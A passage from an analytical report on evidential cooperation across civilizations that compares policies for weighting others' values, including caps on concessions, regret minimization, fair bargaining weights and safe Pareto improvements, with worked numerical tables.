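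Let *f* be the average overlap between our values and those of other civilizations. If *f* is 0.2, we care a fifth as much about a benefit to a random civilization's values as about the same benefit to our own. Without ECL, we should help the random civilization if *x* is less than *f*. With ECL, our choice is also evidence about what others choose. Let *a* be our average correlation with other civilizations when we weight each by its overlap with our values, and *b* the average when we weight each by its lack of overlap. We should then help if

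x < f + (b/a)(1 − f)

Finnveden guesses that *f* is about 18% and *b*/*a* about one third, which makes the threshold 0.45, about 2.5 times what it would be without ECL. He calls these numbers terrible, and thinks that further work would put the multiplier between 1.5 and 10. The next table shows how the threshold for *x* changes with each guess under his formula.

| Average overlap *f* | b/a = 0 | b/a = 0.1 | b/a = 1/3 | b/a = 1 |
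|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 18% | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1 |

If our decisions correlate only with those of agents who share our values, *b*/*a* is 0 and ECL changes nothing. If they correlate equally with everyone's, we should help whenever the other civilization gains more than we lose. Overestimating every correlation by the same factor doesn't change the threshold for helping, because only the ratio matters. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* argues that our influence over others' decisions weakens as they become less like us, and that we may be able to use only a small fraction of it. This affects the threshold only if our influence weakens more for agents whose values differ from ours.

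Projection makes agents give too much here, whereas in Treutlein's examples agents who overestimated their own numbers gave too little. Someone who thinks the overlap is 50% when it is 18% will give up as much as 0.67 of a unit when she should stop at 0.45, because she overestimates how likely a random civilization is to share her values. Phantoms lower the threshold, from 0.45 to about 0.23 if half of everyone's help reaches nobody. None of these errors changes the suffering reducer's choice, where *x* is 0.01, unless overlap and *b*/*a* are both close to zero or almost all help reaches nobody.

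The model assumes that other civilizations face a similar choice with a similar *x*, which Finnveden finds a bit shaky but acceptable for a first analysis.

### Starting from the values found on Earth

Gloor proposes a procedure for people who want to act on ECL now. They would start with value systems that exist on Earth, weighted by how many of their supporters take ECL seriously and how influential those supporters are. They would then make these weights more equal, to correct for views that became popular through accidents of history. Surveys of moral intuitions, including those of people who reject ECL, could help.

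The cooperator then finds out which projects matter most to each value system, ideally by asking its supporters. They can point out her mistakes, which is a large advantage over guessing about aliens. For unfamiliar value systems, Gloor suggests drawing lots to decide which to study, with chances that reflect how common each one is. Someone who draws a rare value system will then be unusually well placed to help it. The cooperator also adjusts projects to do less harm to other values, gives extra weight to value systems that lose out from these adjustments, and concentrates on what she can do better than other cooperators on Earth.

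Suppose three value systems have 70%, 20% and 10% of the supporters on Earth. Flattening these shares by averaging them with equal shares gives about 52%, 27% and 22%. The table shows how much of the achievable value an agent loses by using each set of weights, assuming square-root returns.

| True weights | Loss with Earth's shares | Loss with half-flattened shares | Loss with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
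| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| Equal | 21% | 7% | 0% |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 67% | 44% | 21% |

Partial flattening does little harm if Earth is typical and helps a great deal if it isn't. But the result depends on how the agent divides values into separate systems. If it splits the smallest value system into two equal branches and then flattens as before, their combined share rises from 22% to 30%. An agent that lists every branch of its own tradition separately could therefore favor its own values without noticing.

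Drawing lots doesn't favor value systems that we overestimate our ability to help, whereas picking the one we seem able to help most does. Gloor doesn't mention this advantage. Starting from values found on Earth also rules out values that nobody holds, although some on the list may be rare elsewhere. The procedure leaves out values that never arose on Earth, and it offers no particular protection against extorters.

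Gloor himself says it isn't obvious that the procedure would still produce gains given all the ways it could go wrong. Many of its steps rely on intuition, which leaves room for projection. He recommends a final check against Oesterheld's rules of thumb, such as asking whether cooperators with other values would plausibly reach the same decision.

### Leaving the estimate to successors

Some actions serve the compromise whatever values it includes. Oesterheld's examples are researching what cooperators value, spreading the idea of ECL, and ensuring that future AI systems can cooperate in this way. An agent can take these actions without knowing anyone else's values, but it has to be confident that its successors will be able to learn them.

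Whether to leave the decision to a successor also depends on what the successor does if it can't identify the right values. In the earlier example, a value system had a hundred possible versions and half the weight in the compromise. Guessing the version gained 0.5% over serving only one's own values, while knowing it gained 41%. Suppose an agent can either act on its guess or hand all its resources to a successor. If a successor that can't identify the right version falls back on the agent's own values, a success rate of just over 1% justifies waiting. If it instead spends everything on goals that no partner has, the success rate must be above 71%.

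Successors must also be willing to carry out the compromise once they know whom it favors. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each control a cake machine. One likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other the reverse. Each can send one cake to itself or 1.2 cakes to the other. Both machines will make the same flavor, but the agents don't yet know which. The table shows each agent's expected value before they learn the flavor, assuming that the flavors are equally likely and that a cake is worth 2 to the agent who prefers its flavor and 1 to the other.

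| What the agents do | Agent who prefers the flavor | Other agent | Expected value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own cake | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| They learn the flavor, then choose weights that benefit both | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| They keep the equal weights chosen beforehand | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Both do best in expectation by committing to equal weights, but whoever turns out to dislike the flavor then has a reason to back out. A better-informed successor would face the same temptation. Oesterheld doubts that new information would shift the weights much, because nobody will know enough about the whole multiverse. Gloor is more skeptical, because even a vague feeling of being on the winning side can be someone's real reason for committing, and agents without that feeling lack that reason.

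If successors learn more, they can correct projection, a bias toward simple values, and mistaken beliefs in phantoms, unless they inherit the methods that caused these errors. Extorters could become a bigger problem, because a successor that can model distant civilizations in detail can also work out what they might threaten. Under this policy, the agent gives up some control over the outcome and anything it could have achieved by acting earlier.

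### Setting the weights fairly

Agents could also choose weights that are fair to everyone, so that each has a reason to take part. One simple method is range normalization, which rescales every utility function to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Oesterheld objects that it can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise. If a millionaire and a beggar get equal weight, the millionaire devotes half her resources to the beggar's wishes and receives little in return.

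A compromise can favor one agent over another even when both have equal resources. Oesterheld compares an agent who cares mainly about one rarely achievable outcome with another who divides all outcomes into good and bad. Most decisions affect the second agent's score much more than the first's, so the compromise usually favors the second.

Range normalization also rewards the ability to do harm. Suppose your utility normally varies between 0 and 10, and someone becomes able to lower it to −90. The range is now ten times as wide, so an ordinary gain to you counts for a tenth as much as before.

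Variance normalization instead rescales utility functions so that they have the same variance across possible outcomes. Oesterheld considers this promising because, under certain assumptions, it gives everyone the same influence over the result. Treutlein shows that it too can leave an agent worse off. In his example, two players each have two options, and each player's payoff is the sum of what they get from both players' choices.

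| Choice | Value for Player 1 | Value for Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 acts selfishly | 0 | −3 |
| Player 1 helps | −1 | 0 |
| Player 2's first option | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2's second option | −3 | 2 |

Without a compromise, Player 1 acts selfishly and Player 2 takes the first option, so both get 0. If all four combinations are equally likely, the two utility functions have the same variance, so variance normalization gives them equal weight. The sum is then highest if Player 1 helps, which leaves Player 1 with −1 and Player 2 with 3. Player 1 has no reason to agree to this, because Player 2 has nothing to offer in return.

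Oesterheld suggests choosing the weights so that everyone expects the same gain. This still requires comparing different agents' utilities, but he argues that a mistaken comparison affects only how the agents divide the gains, not whether everyone gains. He leaves open what to measure the gains against, and suggests that each value system's gain should perhaps be proportional to the resources it contributes.

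Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution. Its result doesn't depend on the units used to measure each agent's utility, and by definition it never leaves an agent worse off than at the disagreement point. It also follows from a short list of plausible axioms, so distant agents might settle on it independently.

These guarantees hold only if the agents' information is correct. Suppose types A and B are equally common and have square-root returns, but everyone believes that A makes up 80% of agents. Under the Nash bargaining solution, everyone then spends about 18% of their resources on B's values. They expect A to gain 13% and B to gain 112% compared with no cooperation. In fact, A gains 81% and B loses 15%.

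A fair method has to start from an estimate of who exists and what they want, so it doesn't correct for projection, overrated simple values or phantoms. How well it resists extorters depends on whether its disagreement point includes threats.

### Capping concessions and limiting regret

An agent that can't rely on its estimates of other civilizations' values can still limit the damage from errors. It might cap the share of its resources it spends on those values, or choose the policy that minimizes its worst possible regret. The analysis of both policies here is original to this report.

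The table shows the effect of a cap for two equally common types. The losses are what an agent gives up if all its supposed partners are phantoms. The gains assume that the partners are real and apply the same cap. The logarithmic columns again assume a billion units of resources.

| Largest share spent on others | Loss to phantoms, square-root returns | Gain with real partners, square-root returns | Loss to phantoms, logarithmic returns | Gain with real partners, logarithmic returns |
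|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 9% | 0.05% | 78% |
| 10% | 5% | 26% | 0.5% | 88% |
| 20% | 11% | 34% | 1% | 91% |
| 50% | 29% | 41% | 3% | 93% |

With square-root returns, a 10% cap preserves almost two thirds of the gain from full cooperation while cutting the possible loss from 29% to 5%. The agent needs to know little beyond how losing resources affects its own values. A cap also makes extortion less profitable. In the earlier example, Alice's threat to get $1,000 was worth making if Bob was more than one third likely to pay. If he will never pay more than $100, the threat is worth making only if he is more than five sixths likely to pay. But a cap doesn't help an agent that gives too little because of projection, or one that gives everything the cap allows to the wrong value systems.

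Minimizing the worst regret requires a list of plausible possibilities, but no probabilities. An agent's regret is how far it falls short of what it could have achieved if it had known the truth. Suppose an agent with square-root returns knows only that its partners either do not exist or are as numerous as its own type and certain to choose as it does. If it gives them about 17% of its resources, its regret in either case is about 9% of what it could achieve alone. Giving nothing risks a regret of 41%, and giving half risks 29%.

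The best choice of weights depends heavily on what the agent puts on the list. In the table of Earth's value systems, equal weights have the smallest worst loss if all three rows are plausible. If the agent rules out the last row, the half-flattened weights are better, with a worst loss of 7% instead of 21%.

The policy also does badly against extorters. In the earlier comparison of three populations, the largest regret is 0.5 for always paying and 4.0 for always refusing. An agent that minimizes its worst regret will therefore pay, even if it is almost sure that most extorters threaten only those who pay. To avoid this, it could decide separately how to respond to threats.

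### Improvements that don't require agreement on what is fair

Safe Pareto improvements also don't rely on probabilities, but they address uncertainty about how agents will bargain. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. If both representatives send armies to claim it, the countries go to war and each loses 3 units of utility.

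The countries can instead tell their representatives to make demands without raising armies, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same strategic problem as before and should make the same demands. If their demands clash, each country now gets 1 instead of losing 3. Neither country has to predict what the representatives will do. But each must make its instructions conditional on the other's, or one of them could send an army against an unarmed rival.

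*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies computer programs that can read one another's code. In one example, two people's AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Each person prefers a different time, worth 3 to that person and 1 to the other, and a third time is worth 1 to both. If each assistant insists on its own person's favorite, there is no meeting and both people get 0. The programs can avoid this by agreeing in advance to fall back on the third time if their demands clash. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions about players' beliefs, each player will be willing to use a program that guarantees at least the worst payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 here.

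These results depend on agents being able to inspect each other, and DiGiovanni and colleagues leave weaker assumptions to future work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that this transparency could also make aggressive commitments more credible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, find many more opportunities for improvement when players can pay each other, but the players must make binding commitments together. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that others can verify afterward. Civilizations that never interact can't do any of these things. DiGiovanni's research agenda lists as an open question whether some of these improvements could work when agents can't verify exactly how others would have behaved.

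Without inspection, Alice and Bob do worse than they could because they use different rates to trade off their values. If Alice treats a unit of Bob's utility as worth *a* units of hers, and Bob uses a rate of *b*, Bob ends up with *a* + *b* and Alice with 15 − (*a*² + *b*²)/2. If both switch to the average of their rates, Bob gets the same amount and Alice gains (*a* − *b*)²/4. This is a safe Pareto improvement because it never leaves either of them worse off.

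But Alice can't calculate the average without knowing Bob's rate. Suppose she uses 1.5 and he uses 2.5, but she thinks he uses 3. She switches to 2.25, while Bob, who knows her rate, switches to 2. Alice ends up with about 10.47, less than the 10.75 she would have had if neither had switched. Correlation doesn't solve this problem, because even if her decision to use the average is evidence that Bob will too, she can't infer his original rate from it.

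Safe Pareto improvements help agents who understand each other's values but may bargain badly. They don't help agents learn what a distant civilization wants or whether it exists. Civilizations in separate universes also can't fight over territory, so apart from threats, they have less to gain from making conflict harmless.

### The policies compared

The table rates how much protection each policy gives against the four errors.

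| Policy | Projection | Overrated simple values | Overrated extorters | Phantom partners | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help only when it is cheap | Good | Some | Good, if threats don't count toward the benefit | Some | Trades with smaller margins |
| Favor shared concerns | None | None | Some | Good | Values that few agents share |
| Start from Earth's values | Some | Some | None | Some | Values not found on Earth |
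| Leave it to successors | Good, if they learn more | Good, if they learn more | None | Good, if they learn more | Early gains and some control |
| Set weights fairly | None | None | Depends on the disagreement point | None | Simplicity |
| Cap concessions | None | None | Some | Good | Part of the gains from real partners |
| Minimize the worst regret | Some | Some | None | Good | Some expected value |
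| Use safe Pareto improvements | None | None | Some, if extorters can foresee them | None | Little, but agents must be able to inspect each other |
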